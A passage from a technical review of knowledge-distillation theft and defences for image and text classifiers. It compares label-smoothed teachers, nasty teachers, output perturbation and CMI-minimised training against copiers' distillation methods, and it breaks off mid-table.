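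They compared students at equal entropy to test whether the flatness of the teacher's outputs could explain the difference. The unsmoothed teacher needed a temperature of 5.638 to match the flatness of the smoothed teacher's outputs at T = 3. At these settings, its ResNet-18 student scored 78.7%, against 78.2% for the smoothed teacher's, and its MobileNet-V2 student scored 79.3%, against 79.0%. They argue that flatness cannot be the full explanation, because smoothing still made a difference.

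With both teachers at T = 3, students of the smoothed teacher trailed by 2.6 points for ResNet-18 and 2.3 for MobileNet-V2. Matching the entropy cut these gaps to 0.5 and 0.4, so about four fifths of the apparent harm came from using one temperature for two teachers whose logits differ in scale. Systematic diffusion, or anything else specific to smoothing, could explain only the remaining fifth.

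At T = 64 the gaps are large again. On CUB, the smoothed teacher's student was 6.5 points worse with ResNet-18, 5.0 worse with MobileNet-V2 and 2.6 worse with ResNet-50. The two teachers' entropies agree to three decimal places at this temperature, but their outputs can still carry different information, because both distributions are nearly uniform and all the information is in tiny departures from uniformity. The student is in effect fitting the teacher's raw scores, and smoothing seems to make those scores a worse training signal, at least on CUB.

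This supports Chandrasegaran and colleagues' reading of the digit experiment. Müller and colleagues trained that student to match the teacher's logits directly, with a weight of 0.6 on this part of the loss. Matching logits amounts to distilling at a high temperature, where a smoothed teacher would likely do badly.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the negative finding of Müller and colleagues to higher temperatures, but this explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result less well, because the smoothed teachers in that experiment were used at T = 1. Students of the unsmoothed teacher did better than students trained with label smoothing alone at every temperature tested, including T = 1, but students of the smoothed teachers did not. So smoothing the teacher harmed students in at least one case at the temperature that is supposed to be safe.

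Other differences between the experiments may account for this. Müller and colleagues smoothed more heavily, and their teacher fitted its training images almost perfectly, which brings its outputs closer to the theoretical optimum, where they carry no information beyond the label. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, so there are fewer pairs of similar classes for smoothing to separate. No one in this exchange varied these factors one at a time.

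### When the copier chooses the temperature

Most of this research is about which teacher an engineer should use, but to deter copying, label smoothing has to lower the accuracy of the best student a copier can get by trying different temperatures. Ye and colleagues point out that anyone who has the full probabilities can apply any temperature to them. A copier can therefore train students at several temperatures, compare them on some labelled images and keep the best.

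The next table shows the best student of each teacher for five combinations of student and image collection, using results published by Chandrasegaran and colleagues. They did not make this comparison; the best students were selected and the gaps calculated from their tables for this report. The figures after ± are the standard deviations they reported, over two runs for MobileNet-V2 and three for the others.

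| Student and data | Best with unsmoothed teacher | Best with smoothed teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.55 ± 0.12 (T = 1) | 71.62 ± 0.11 (T = 1) | +0.07 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.50 ± 0.23 (T = 1) | 77.04 ± 0.06 (T = 1) | +0.53 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 80.81 ± 0.31 (T = 2) | 80.95 ± 0.03 (T = 1) | +0.14 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 82.90 ± 0.34 (T = 1) | 83.74 ± 0.14 (T = 1) | +0.84 |
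| MobileNet-V2, CUB | 81.90 ± 0.02 (T = 2) | 81.73 ± 0.26 (T = 1) | −0.16 |

In four of the five cases, the student does slightly better with the smoothed teacher. Only MobileNet-V2 does worse, by 0.16 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the smoothed result. The two ResNet-18 gaps are also within the noise. The two ResNet-50 improvements are probably real, because they are more than twice the larger standard deviation in their rows.

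Some of these standard deviations look unreliable, probably because of a copying error. In the three middle rows, the value for the smoothed teacher's student is identical to the one reported for the top-five accuracy of the unsmoothed teacher's student, and the two also match at every other temperature for these three students. If the standard deviation for the unsmoothed teacher's student is used for both, the ResNet-50 gaps are still about three standard errors from zero.

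Chandrasegaran and colleagues also trained two other students at T = 1 and T = 3, but did not report the spread between runs. EfficientNet-B0's best score on ImageNet was 69.9% with the smoothed teacher and 68.9% with the unsmoothed one. ConvNeXt-T, a more recent design, reached 86.9% on CUB with the smoothed teacher and 86.6% with the unsmoothed one. Zhou and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a smoothed teacher at low temperature can notably improve distillation. "Notably" is a reasonable description of the results for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, but hardly of those for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

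For two of the five combinations, the published results also allow a comparison with a student trained with smoothing but no teacher. In both, the student and the smoothed teacher are ResNet-50s, and the teacher was trained on true labels with smoothing and without a teacher of its own, so its score can serve as the baseline. On CUB, the teacher scored 82.1% and its distilled student scored 83.7% after the same number of passes through the data. On ImageNet, the scores were 76.2% and 77.0%, though the student trained for 200 passes and the teacher for only 90. So on CUB at least, training on a smoothed teacher's outputs gave higher accuracy than smoothing alone, contrary to the CIFAR-10 result.

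An owner could smooth more heavily, but in the one test of this, with MobileNet-V2 on CUB, doing so reduced the teacher's accuracy more than the copier's. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the copier's best score by 0.2 points, from 81.7% to 81.5%; the copier 's best score with an unsmoothed teacher was 81.9%. The teacher's own accuracy fell by 0.7 points, from 82.1% to 81.4%, slightly below the 81.6% it reached without smoothing.

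Smoothing does hurt a copier who chooses the temperature carelessly. With the smoothed ImageNet teacher, a ResNet-18 student trained at T = 3 would be about 5 points worse than one trained at T = 1. Raising the temperature is common practice in distillation, so a copier who trains only one student could end up with the worse one. But the copier can avoid this by training another student at T = 1 and testing both.

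### The copier's other options

Four temperatures are a coarse search, and a real copier could search more thoroughly. None of these experiments went below T = 1, although a lower temperature, such as 0.7, would sharpen the outputs of a teacher that smoothing had made too flat. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes setting the temperature separately for each example and for teacher and student, on the grounds that one global value leaves some targets too sharp and others too flat. The best scores in the table are therefore a lower limit on what a copier could get from either teacher, and further tuning might help with one teacher more than the other.

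Every comparison so far also gave the student the full training set. This may understate how much a teacher helps a copier who has few images. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation and label smoothing without a teacher improved students by similar amounts on all of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but on smaller fractions of the data distillation kept its advantage and smoothing did not. It is not known how much of that advantage remains when the teacher is smoothed, which matters because an outsider may well lack the owner's data.

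The erased information may still have been useful, even though the gaps in the table are small. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) tested the opposite of smoothing by training teachers whose outputs varied more among examples with the same label. In all three teacher-student pairs tested, these teachers produced better students than ordinary teachers did at every combination of eight teacher temperatures and three student temperatures. Adjusting the ordinary teachers' temperature did not make up the difference.

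*Label Smoothing++* (2025) offers similar evidence. In its method, the network learns a matrix that sets how much of the probability taken from the correct class goes to each wrong class, instead of dividing it equally. Networks trained this way were the most effective teachers in the paper's comparison. Students trained on targets from the matrix alone did worse than students trained with a teacher's output for each image. The matrix contains the general resemblances between classes, so the difference suggests that students also benefit from the information about individual images in a teacher's outputs.

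Smoothing mainly removes information about individual images, and students of a smoothed teacher probably lose something as a result. In most of the ImageNet and CUB experiments, the teacher's higher accuracy and better separation of similar classes seem to have made up for this loss. An owner can't rely on the loss alone for protection, because a copier who distils at T = 1 gets these benefits along with it.

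## The smoothing-trained student as the test of undistillability

Comparing the students of smoothed and unsmoothed teachers shows how much the defence weakens a copied model, but not whether the defended teacher is still worth copying. Yang and Ye (2024) proposed a test for this in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*. They call a teacher distillable if some distillation method can use its outputs to train a student that is more accurate than the same student trained alone with label smoothing. Ye and colleagues adopted the test and defined it relative to a particular student, so a teacher may be distillable for one network design but not another.

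In symbols, let A_M(S) be the accuracy that student S reaches with distillation method M, and let A_LS(S) be its accuracy as a smoothing-trained student. The teacher is distillable for S if

A_M(S) > A_LS(S) for at least one method M

and undistillable for S if no method achieves this. A teacher is undistillable without qualification if the same holds for every student. Ye and colleagues consider only logit-based methods. The test places no condition on how the owner trained the teacher, so it applies equally to defences that have nothing to do with smoothing.

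Ye and colleagues give two reasons for comparing against a smoothing-trained student. The first, which Müller and colleagues had already given, is that a teacher is worth using only if it beats label smoothing. The second is that distillation, they say, turns into label smoothing as the temperature grows without limit, so a student distilled from a distillable teacher should do no worse than the smoothing-trained student. Whether this is true depends on whether the loss divides the student's logits by the temperature as well as the teacher's.

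### Distillation at very high temperatures

Suppose the copier divides only the teacher's logits by T. The student's loss is then

(1−β) H(y, p) + β H(p^t(T), p)

As T grows, each of the teacher's logits divided by T approaches 0, and its probability for each of the K classes approaches 1/K. In the limit the loss becomes

(1−β) H(y, p) + β H(u, p)

where u is the uniform distribution. This is exactly the label smoothing loss with α = β, and nothing of the teacher remains in it. For large T, the teacher's probability for class k is about

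1/K + (z^t_k − z̄^t)/(KT)

where z^t_k is the teacher's logit for that class and z̄^t is the mean of all its logits. With ten classes, a logit 3 above the mean gives a probability of about 0.103 at T = 100 and 0.1003 at T = 1,000.

The argument holds only if β is below 1. A copier with no true labels has to set β = 1, and as the temperature goes to infinity, its student's targets become uniform and it learns nothing. But at any finite temperature, a student that matched its targets exactly would still rank the classes as the teacher does, because the temperature would change only the scale of its logits. Müller and colleagues trained with β = 1 and kept the student's temperature at 1 because the student can learn the scale itself.

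The standard loss divides the student's logits by T as well and multiplies the distillation term by T². The slope of that term with respect to the student's logit z_k is

βT (p_k(T) − p^t_k(T))

Both probabilities approach 1/K, but the factor T magnifies the shrinking difference between them. Applying the approximation above to both models gives a slope of about

(β/K) [(z_k − z̄) − (z^t_k − z̄^t)]

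This is the slope for the logit matching that Hinton and colleagues described, so the teacher's information is preserved. For example, with ten classes, if the teacher's logit for "dog" is 3 above its mean and the student's is 1 above its mean, the slope is about −0.2β at both T = 100 and T = 1,000.

If the copier softens both the teacher's and the student's outputs but omits the factor T², the distillation term goes to zero as the temperature T grows, leaving ordinary training on the true one-hot labels.

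Ye and colleagues credit the smoothing limit to Zheng and Yang (2024), but *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* contains no such theorem. For the standard loss, Zheng and Yang cite Hinton and colleagues' result that the limit is logit matching, and they argue that the resemblance to label smoothing ends as soon as T rises above 1. However, they also propose softening only the teacher's outputs, and the smoothing limit follows from that version of the loss in the one step shown above.

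What Zheng and Yang prove is a relation between the two losses at any finite temperature. Written with cross-entropies, it is

H(p^t(T), p) = T·H(p^t(T), p(T)) − (T−1)·R(p)

where R is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a generalisation of ordinary entropy. Because of the minus sign, minimising the left-hand side rewards the student for spreading its probability. Softening only the teacher therefore amounts to standard distillation plus a penalty on confidence, which resembles what label smoothing does.

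The penalty seems to help. On CIFAR-100, students trained with the teacher-only version beat students trained with standard distillation in all 13 teacher-student pairs, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Zheng and Yang tuned the temperature for each pair, and the best values were mostly between 3 and 10, far from the limit. *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) still describes softening both the teacher's and the student's outputs as a common formulation of distillation.

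The wrong attribution has little effect on the definition, because the definition lets a copier use any method, including one that softens only the teacher. A copier with true labels can always match the smoothing-trained student, apart from random variation between runs, by setting β to the best smoothing factor and raising T far enough. The best student of an undistillable teacher should therefore tie with the smoothing-trained student, and any clear shortfall means that the experimenter's search missed an option the copier had. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the best students of the defended teachers fell short by up to 0.3 points, which could reflect a missed option or noise.

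### Is distillation a form of smoothing?

The test treats label smoothing as distillation without the teacher's knowledge. This makes most sense if the two methods otherwise help a student in the same way, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing. Both methods pull the student towards a second distribution alongside the true labels, and they differ only in whether that distribution comes from a teacher or is fixed in advance.

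Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for a single pass through CIFAR-100, after which it classified only 15.48% of test images correctly. Distilling this network into MobileNetV2 still raised the student's accuracy from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet-18 raised it to 71.05%, so the barely trained teacher provided about 85% of the gain. Learning from the weaker MobileNetV2 also improved ResNet-18, from 75.87% to 77.28%. They concluded that the regularising effect of soft targets matters at least as much as the information the targets contain about similar classes.

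However, a teacher with 15.48% accuracy has learned something, since guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Even a network that confuses maples with oaks has learned that they look alike. The baseline students in these comparisons were trained on plain labels, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of soft labels. A baseline student trained with label smoothing could have separated the two.

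Yuan and colleagues also argue that a higher temperature brings distillation closer to label smoothing. It does make the teacher's output more uniform. But the loss they analyse softens the student's output as well and has no factor T², so at very high temperatures, training with it becomes one-hot training.

Their remaining evidence is a virtual teacher, an output distribution designed by hand that always favours the correct class and treats all the wrong ones alike. They report that it helps a student about as much as a real teacher does. As *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?* (2022) writes out the method, the virtual teacher gives probability a to the correct class and (1−a)/(K−1) to each wrong class. Mixing this output, with weight β, into the one-hot label produces an ordinary smoothed target whose smoothing factor is

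α = β(1−a)K/(K−1)

With 100 classes, β = 0.5 and a = 0.9, α is about 0.05. Without a temperature, the virtual teacher is equivalent to label smoothing, so it can beat label smoothing only through a better choice of α.

Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, rejected the claim that the two methods are equivalent. Label smoothing pulls a student towards the uniform distribution, which always makes it less confident, whereas distillation pulls it towards a teacher, which can make it more or less confident, depending on the teacher. Sultan tested this by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on four text classification tasks with plain labels, with label smoothing, and by distillation at T = 1 from the larger model BERT. He then measured the average entropy of its outputs on the test set, where lower entropy means a more confident model.

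| Task | Entropy: plain | Entropy: smoothing | Entropy: distilled | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: smoothing | Accuracy: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 81.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 88.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 93.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
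| MNLI (does one sentence imply or contradict another?) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.8% |

Smoothing increased the entropy by a factor of three to six, while distillation lowered it on every task. Allowing temperatures up to 64 didn't change this pattern. When Sultan reversed the roles and distilled DistilBERT into BERT, entropy rose on three of the four tasks, though far less than with smoothing. His explanation is that a student takes on its teacher's confidence, and BERT trained on plain labels is more confident than DistilBERT.

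Results on images are mixed. Zheng and Yang trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that distillation at T = 1 made it less confident than plain training did, as smoothing would. At T = 4, with the teacher's and student's outputs both softened, distillation made it more confident. So how closely distillation resembles label smoothing depends on the teacher and the settings.

Sultan's result rules out a general equivalence, but it doesn't show how much of a distilled student's accuracy comes from the teacher's knowledge. A method can raise confidence and still reduce overfitting. Three of his tasks also have only two classes, so the teacher's output shows only how clear-cut an example is, not which of several wrong classes it resembles. On those tasks, a student can't gain from the teacher the kind of knowledge in the example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot.

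If Yuan and colleagues are right, a plainly trained student would be far too easy a baseline to beat, since even a nearly useless teacher would count as distillable. Using a smoothing-trained student instead is then a sensible way to subtract the benefit of soft targets. If Sultan is right, label smoothing is a separate treatment whose effects may include harmful ones. In his table, the smoothing-trained student was less accurate than the plain one on three tasks out of four. Müller and colleagues likewise found that smoothing slightly reduced the accuracy of their AlexNet student on CIFAR-10. In such cases, a distilled student could beat the smoothing-trained student while still being less accurate than the plain one. The simplest fix is to include α = 0 when tuning the comparison student, so that the baseline is the better of smoothed and plain training.

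### A copier without labels

The smoothing-trained student needs a true label for every training example. Many copiers won't have these, and getting them may be the main reason to copy. A teacher that always returned the correct class with probability 1 would add nothing for a copier who already had the labels. But a copier with a million unlabelled photographs could use it to label them all, then train a student on those labels, with label smoothing if that helps. The standard test would class this teacher as undistillable, even though Ye and colleagues list data annotation among the investments that an owner wants to protect.

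Students can do very well on a teacher's outputs alone. Zheng and Yang trained seven students on CIFAR-100 without true labels, using a variant of their loss that gives more weight to images where the teacher's output is spread more evenly across the classes. All seven beat the same networks trained on the true labels, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Five also beat students trained with both the labels and standard distillation. These teachers had no defence and had learned from the same images, so their outputs would mostly have pointed to the right class. The teachers would make more mistakes on a copier's own photographs.

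A fairer baseline for this copier is a student trained with smoothing on the labels the copier could get without the teacher. If the copier can't get any, that student does no better than chance, and almost any accurate teacher is distillable. Giving every input in a class the same output doesn't help the owner here, because the output still identifies the class.

### Small margins and tuned baselines

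Even when the copier has every label, the verdict can depend on how the comparison student was tuned. Sultan searched twice for the best smoothing settings on MRPC. Searching nine values of α produced a student with 80.3% test accuracy, while searching 28 values produced one with 78.4%. The finer search did worse because he chose the setting using only 408 validation examples and one run per setting. His distilled student's accuracy also fell, from 82.0% at T = 1 to 80.2% when he tuned the temperature as well. The distilled student with tuned temperature beats the smoothing-trained student from the finer search by 1.8 points but loses to the one from the coarser search by 0.1.

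On SST-2, the smoothing-trained student beat the distilled one by 0.4 points, or about seven of the 1,800 test reviews. An ordinary BERT with no defence therefore counted as undistillable by the one method tried. A single result like this is weak evidence of how well an owner has protected a model.

The definition depends only on whether one student outperforms the other and sets no minimum margin. For a student with 72% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 0.45 percentage points. The error in the difference between two students is usually smaller, because both are tested on the same images, but a gap of 0.1 points is still hard to interpret.

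Ye and colleagues tried seven distillation methods on each teacher, which adds a bias in the other direction. If a teacher were useless, and the scores from all seven methods and from label smoothing varied independently around the same average, label smoothing would come first only one time in eight. The test would therefore usually classify the useless teacher as distillable. A smoothing-trained student that repeatedly comes first is thus better evidence of protection than its small margins suggest.

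### What accuracy leaves out

Two students with similar accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to someone copying a model. In Sultan's MRPC results, the smoothing-trained student had an average entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. It gave nearly every pair of sentences close to even odds, yet its top choice was right 80% of the time. A reader would learn little from its probabilities. The distilled student was only 1.7 points more accurate, but it had learned from BERT to make far more confident predictions.

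A student may also benefit in ways that the chosen test set doesn't measure. Yang and Ye report that their method, Markov distillation, can transfer knowledge from a teacher trained in one domain to a student trained in another. Accuracy on the teacher's original task wouldn't show that benefit, or savings in data or training time.

### All methods and the methods tried

One successful distillation method is enough to prove that a teacher is distillable, but experiments can't prove that it is undistillable, because an untested method might still work. Yang and Ye use a weaker term, KD-resistant, for a teacher that withstands a particular distillation method. Experiments can show this kind of resistance only for the methods they test.

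The history of nasty teachers shows why the distinction matters. An owner trains a nasty teacher to classify correctly but give probabilities as different as possible from a normal network's, so that they mislead a student. *Distilling the Undistillable* aimed to bypass this defence and extract the teacher's information. Yang and Ye then reported that nasty teachers which had resisted the best earlier methods were fully distillable with Markov distillation. Ye and colleagues claim only that their own defended teachers are undistillable by all the methods they tested, and call a formal proof an open challenge.

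A proof would also require a narrower idea of what counts as a distillation method. The definition, taken literally, allows a method that ignores the teacher and trains the student with better data augmentation. If that student beat the one trained with label smoothing, every teacher would count as distillable. The same problem arises in a milder form when a distillation method includes regularisation, such as the entropy term in Zheng and Yang's loss. An experimenter could check for this by running the same method with an uninformative teacher, one that gives every example of a class the same smoothed output, and counting only the accuracy that the real teacher adds.

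## A smoothed teacher against students that choose their method

A copier who fails with one distillation method can try another, so a defence has to hold against the best method available. Ye and colleagues tried seven methods on smoothed teachers. For every pair of networks they tested, at least one method produced a student that beat the smoothing-trained student. They explain this with a measure of how much a teacher's outputs vary among examples of one class, and propose training teachers to keep that variation low.

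### Variation within a class

The measure is conditional mutual information, or CMI. To calculate it for one class, average the teacher's outputs over all the examples with that label, then measure how far each output lies from the average. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an example x with output p_x, in a class y with average output s_y, it is

KL(p_x, s_y) = Σ_k p_x(k) ln( p_x(k) / s_y(k) )

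The distance is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The CMI of a class is the average distance over its examples, and the CMI of the teacher is the average of the class CMIs, weighted by how common each class is. CMI is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and the teacher sees two pictures of cats. It returns (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for the first and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) for the second, so the average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). "Cat" adds nothing to the first output's distance from the average because its probability is the same in both. The other two classes add 0.09 ln 1.8 + 0.01 ln 0.2 = 0.053 − 0.016, or about 0.037 nats. The second output is equally far from the average, so the CMI is about 0.037 nats. If the teacher returned the same output for both pictures, the CMI would be 0.

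CMI gets its name from another interpretation of the same number. If one label is drawn at random according to the teacher's output for a picture, CMI is how much that draw reveals, on average, about which picture went in when the true label is already known. An ideal smoothed teacher therefore scores 0. On Müller and colleagues' estimate, the same teacher scores ln 2, because that estimate also counts information about the label.

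CMI ignores whatever the examples of a class have in common, so a teacher with low CMI hides differences between individual cats but can still reveal which classes resemble each other. If the teacher gave every cat the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for cat, dog and lorry, the CMI would be 0, but a copier could still learn that cats look more like dogs than like lorries.

### Why a copier's temperature matters

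A teacher can have a low CMI at one temperature and a much higher one at another. For example, a more confident teacher might return (0.990, 0.009, 0.001) for one cat and (0.990, 0.001, 0.009) for the other. Its CMI is about 0.004 at T = 1. At T = 2 the first output becomes (0.887, 0.085, 0.028) and the CMI rises to 0.015. It then falls to 0.012 at T = 4 and to less than 0.001 at T = 20, as all the outputs approach the uniform distribution.

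Many real teachers are even more confident than this. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the total probability that undefended teachers gave to the wrong classes. The median was 0.006 on CIFAR-100, 0.0004 on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and less than a millionth on CIFAR-10. At T = 1, most outputs of such a teacher barely differ within a class, even without a defence. Ye and colleagues plotted CMI for the beavers, orchids and motorcycles of CIFAR-100, using an ordinary ResNet-50, and found that it peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.

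The fall in CMI at high temperatures is less reassuring for an owner than it looks, because the standard distillation loss multiplies its teacher term by T². In the example, T² times the CMI rises from 0.06 at T = 2 to 0.36 at T = 20. CMI thus measures how visible the differences are at a given temperature, but it does not limit what a copier with precise probabilities could recover.

### Seven methods against a smoothed teacher

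Ye and colleagues trained their smoothed teachers with α = 0.05, half the usual value, and distilled them into three student designs. Three of the seven methods were made for teachers that want to be copied:

- Ordinary distillation, as Hinton and colleagues described it.
- Decoupled distillation, which splits the loss into a part for the correct class and a part for the wrong ones, so that the copier can weight them separately.
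- DIST, in which the student reproduces the relations among the teacher's predictions rather than their exact values.

The other four were methods a copier could use against an unwilling teacher:

- Markov distillation, the method of Yang and Ye, which includes a trainable transformation.
- High-temperature composition, from *Distilling the Undistillable*.
- Averaging, which uses averages over images with the same label as soft targets.
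- Knockoff Nets, which trains a copy on pairs of inputs and teacher predictions.

The table gives the accuracy of the best student for each pair, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The ± figures come from the paper's appendix.

| Teacher and student | Images | Smoothing-trained student | Best student of the smoothed teacher | Gap in points | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 72.00 ± 0.06 | +0.06 | Markov |
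| VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 72.65 ± 0.18 | 73.52 ± 0.25 | +0.87 | Markov |
| ResNet-50, VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 71.94 ± 0.09 | 71.99 ± 0.16 | +0.05 | Markov |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 78.76 ± 0.08 | 79.37 ± 0.19 | +0.61 | Decoupled |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 63.56 ± 0.06 | 64.23 ± 0.11 | +0.67 | Decoupled |
| ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | TinyImageNet | 60.61 ± 0.15 | 60.93 ± 0.15 | +0.32 | Markov |

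The smoothed teacher failed on all six pairs, but two of the failures are weak evidence. A copier choosing among seven methods would probably come out about a tenth of a point ahead by luck alone, and the two VGG11 gaps are only 0.05 and 0.06. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the other four gaps are between 2.6 and 9 standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be luck.

The choice of method made a large difference. Only 13 of the 42 students, which covered six pairs and seven methods, beat the smoothing-trained student. Markov distillation produced five of these and decoupled distillation four (one by just 0.01 points). Ordinary distillation did so on two of the six pairs, and with the ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 it fell a full point short. Smoothing therefore obstructed copiers who knew only ordinary distillation, but those who tried a few methods usually found one that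 worked.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to temperature. In their plots of CMI against temperature, CMI peaked higher for the smoothed teacher than for the teachers they had trained to keep it low. Information about classes may also have helped the copier. The averaging method gives every image of a class the same target, yet it brought ShuffleNetV2 to 73.01% on CIFAR-100, 0.36 points above smoothing alone. That gap is within two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence.

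### Nasty teachers and how copiers got past them

Six other defences went through the same test, and all six failed it. The best known is the nasty teacher, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained to disagree with a normal network. Its loss is

H(y, p) − w τ² KL(p(τ), p^n(τ))

where p is the nasty teacher's output, p^n the output of a normally trained network, τ a temperature and w a small weight. The first term keeps the correct class on top. The minus sign before the second rewards the teacher for differing from the normal network, and since the top class has to stay where it is, most of the difference goes into the wrong classes. The result is an output with several false peaks. A picture of a bird might get a high score for "dog", for instance.

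The nasty teacher severely reduced an ordinary copier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-50 as the teacher, ShuffleNetV2 reached 71.2% when it trained alone, 74.0% with a normal teacher and 63.2% with a nasty one. MobileNetV2 reached 69.1% alone, 72.8% with the normal teacher and 3.4% with the nasty one. The nasty teacher itself scored 77.1%, one point below the normal teacher. These drops overstate the protection, because a copier with labelled images would notice a student at 3% and discard it. The defence can therefore take away at most the gain over training alone.

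*Distilling the Undistillable* recovered much of that gain with two attacks. The first, high-temperature composition, softens the teacher's outputs at temperatures up to 100 or 200, so that the false peaks no longer hide the probabilities of the other wrong classes. It then mixes the result with the true label to restore the peak on the correct class. In the second, the copier trains a new network to give different outputs from the nasty teacher, then another to differ from that one, and so on, and distils from the average of them all. Each network has its own false peaks, which partly cancel in the average, whereas real resemblances between classes tend to recur. For a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging brought the outputs closer to the undefended teacher's, reducing the divergence from 14.6 to 5.8.

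With a nasty ResNet-50 on the same images, ordinary distillation gave ShuffleNetV2 an accuracy of 62.8%. High-temperature composition raised this to 72.4%, and the averaged networks raised it to 73.3%. The student reached 71.4% without a teacher and 73.9% with a normal one, so the averaged networks recovered about three quarters of the benefit of copying.

The baseline here was a plainly trained student, which is easier to beat than one trained with label smoothing. Ye and colleagues' ShuffleNetV2 reached 72.65% with smoothing alone, slightly more than high-temperature composition achieved in this example. The attack described in the paper also softens only the teacher's outputs, which at very high temperatures turns distillation into label smoothing. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from label smoothing rather than from the teacher.

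A further experiment suggests that the attack does extract knowledge. With the attack, ShuffleNetV2 reached 74.2% on CIFAR-100 without any true labels, so all of that accuracy depended on the teacher. Ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher reached 64.4%. The attack's result is also higher than either laboratory got by training ShuffleNetV2 with true labels and no teacher, though differences in training make comparisons between laboratories rough.

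With Yang and Ye's Markov distillation, students of nasty teachers then beat the stricter baseline. In later tests by Ye and colleagues, a VGG11 student reached 73.44% with a nasty VGG16 teacher, which was trained to harm its students' performance. That was 1.50 points more than with smoothing alone, the widest margin for any defence in their comparison.

The remaining defences change less about the teacher. The semantic nasty teacher variant aims to break up the relations between classes with similar meanings. A stingy teacher is an ordinary network that releases only part of its output, in these tests a tenth of the values. Output perturbation alters the probabilities just before the owner releases them. Ye and colleagues tested three forms: a fixed mathematical function called the reverse sigmoid, a small network that generates the changes (APGP), and a method that turns the student's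 training steps away from the direction the true outputs would produce (MAD).

Ullah and Khojasteh point out that copiers can learn to invert fixed perturbations. Their defence calculates a new perturbation for each query, using a hidden stand-in for the copier's student, and limits it so that the top class never changes. Against copiers without labels, it lowered the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17.4 points without reducing the teacher's accuracy. But a copier could ignore the probabilities and train on the top class alone, and a student trained this way was 17.1 points more accurate than the one that used the probabilities. The defence can therefore remove the advantage of soft targets, but the copier can still use the teacher to label its data.

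### Training a teacher to keep CMI low

Since copiers can choose the temperature, Ye and colleagues wanted a teacher whose outputs vary little at any temperature. Their method, CMI-minimised training or CMIM, adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy:

average H(y, p) + λ Σ_y P(y) max_T CMI_y(T)

Here P(y) is the share of examples in class y, CMI_y(T) is the CMI of that class at temperature T, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each class has its own maximum because a copier could use a different temperature for each.

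The network can't search every temperature at every training step, so the method replaces the maximum with an approximation. It draws N temperatures at random and calculates

(1/ω) ln[ (1/N) Σ_i exp(ω CMI_y(T_i)) ]

The exponential gives more weight to larger values, and the result approaches the maximum as ω grows. But ω has to stay moderate, because training broke down numerically at 40 and above. With ω = 25, CMI values of 0.37, 1.48 and 1.19 give 1.44, close to the largest. Values a hundred times smaller give 0.0104, barely above their average of 0.0101. So once training has made the CMI small, the penalty depends more on the average CMI across temperatures than on the CMI at the worst temperature, which is the one a copier would look for.

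A second difficulty is that CMI depends on the average output of each class, which shifts whenever the network's weights change. Ye and colleagues get round this by treating the average as a separate quantity Q. For any fixed Q, the mean divergence of the outputs from Q equals the CMI plus the divergence of the true average from Q. It is lowest, and equal to the CMI, when Q is the true average. Training can therefore alternate between two updates:

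1. For each class, take a batch of images with that label, soften the outputs at each of the N temperatures, and set Q for each temperature to their average.
2. Hold every Q fixed and adjust the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy and the penalty.

The method draws new temperatures at the start of each pass through the data. Training takes slightly longer than usual.

CMIM and label smoothing both pull the outputs for a class together, but towards different points. Smoothing sets a target that gives all the wrong classes equal probability. The CMIM penalty only pulls the outputs towards each other, while the cross-entropy pushes them towards the one-hot label. In principle, their common output could still show which classes are similar.

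### What each defence cost and how it fared

CMIM was the only defence that passed. Ye and colleagues tested it on the six pairs in the earlier table and two more from ImageNet, and none of the 56 resulting students beat its counterpart trained with label smoothing alone. The next table compares all eight defences. The second column shows the best student's accuracy relative to label smoothing alone, and the third shows how much the defence changed the teacher's accuracy relative to ordinary training.

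| Defence (pairs tested) | Best student's margin, in points | Change in teacher's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (4) | +0.03 to +0.21 | 0.00 |
| APGP (4) | +0.17 to +1.10 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
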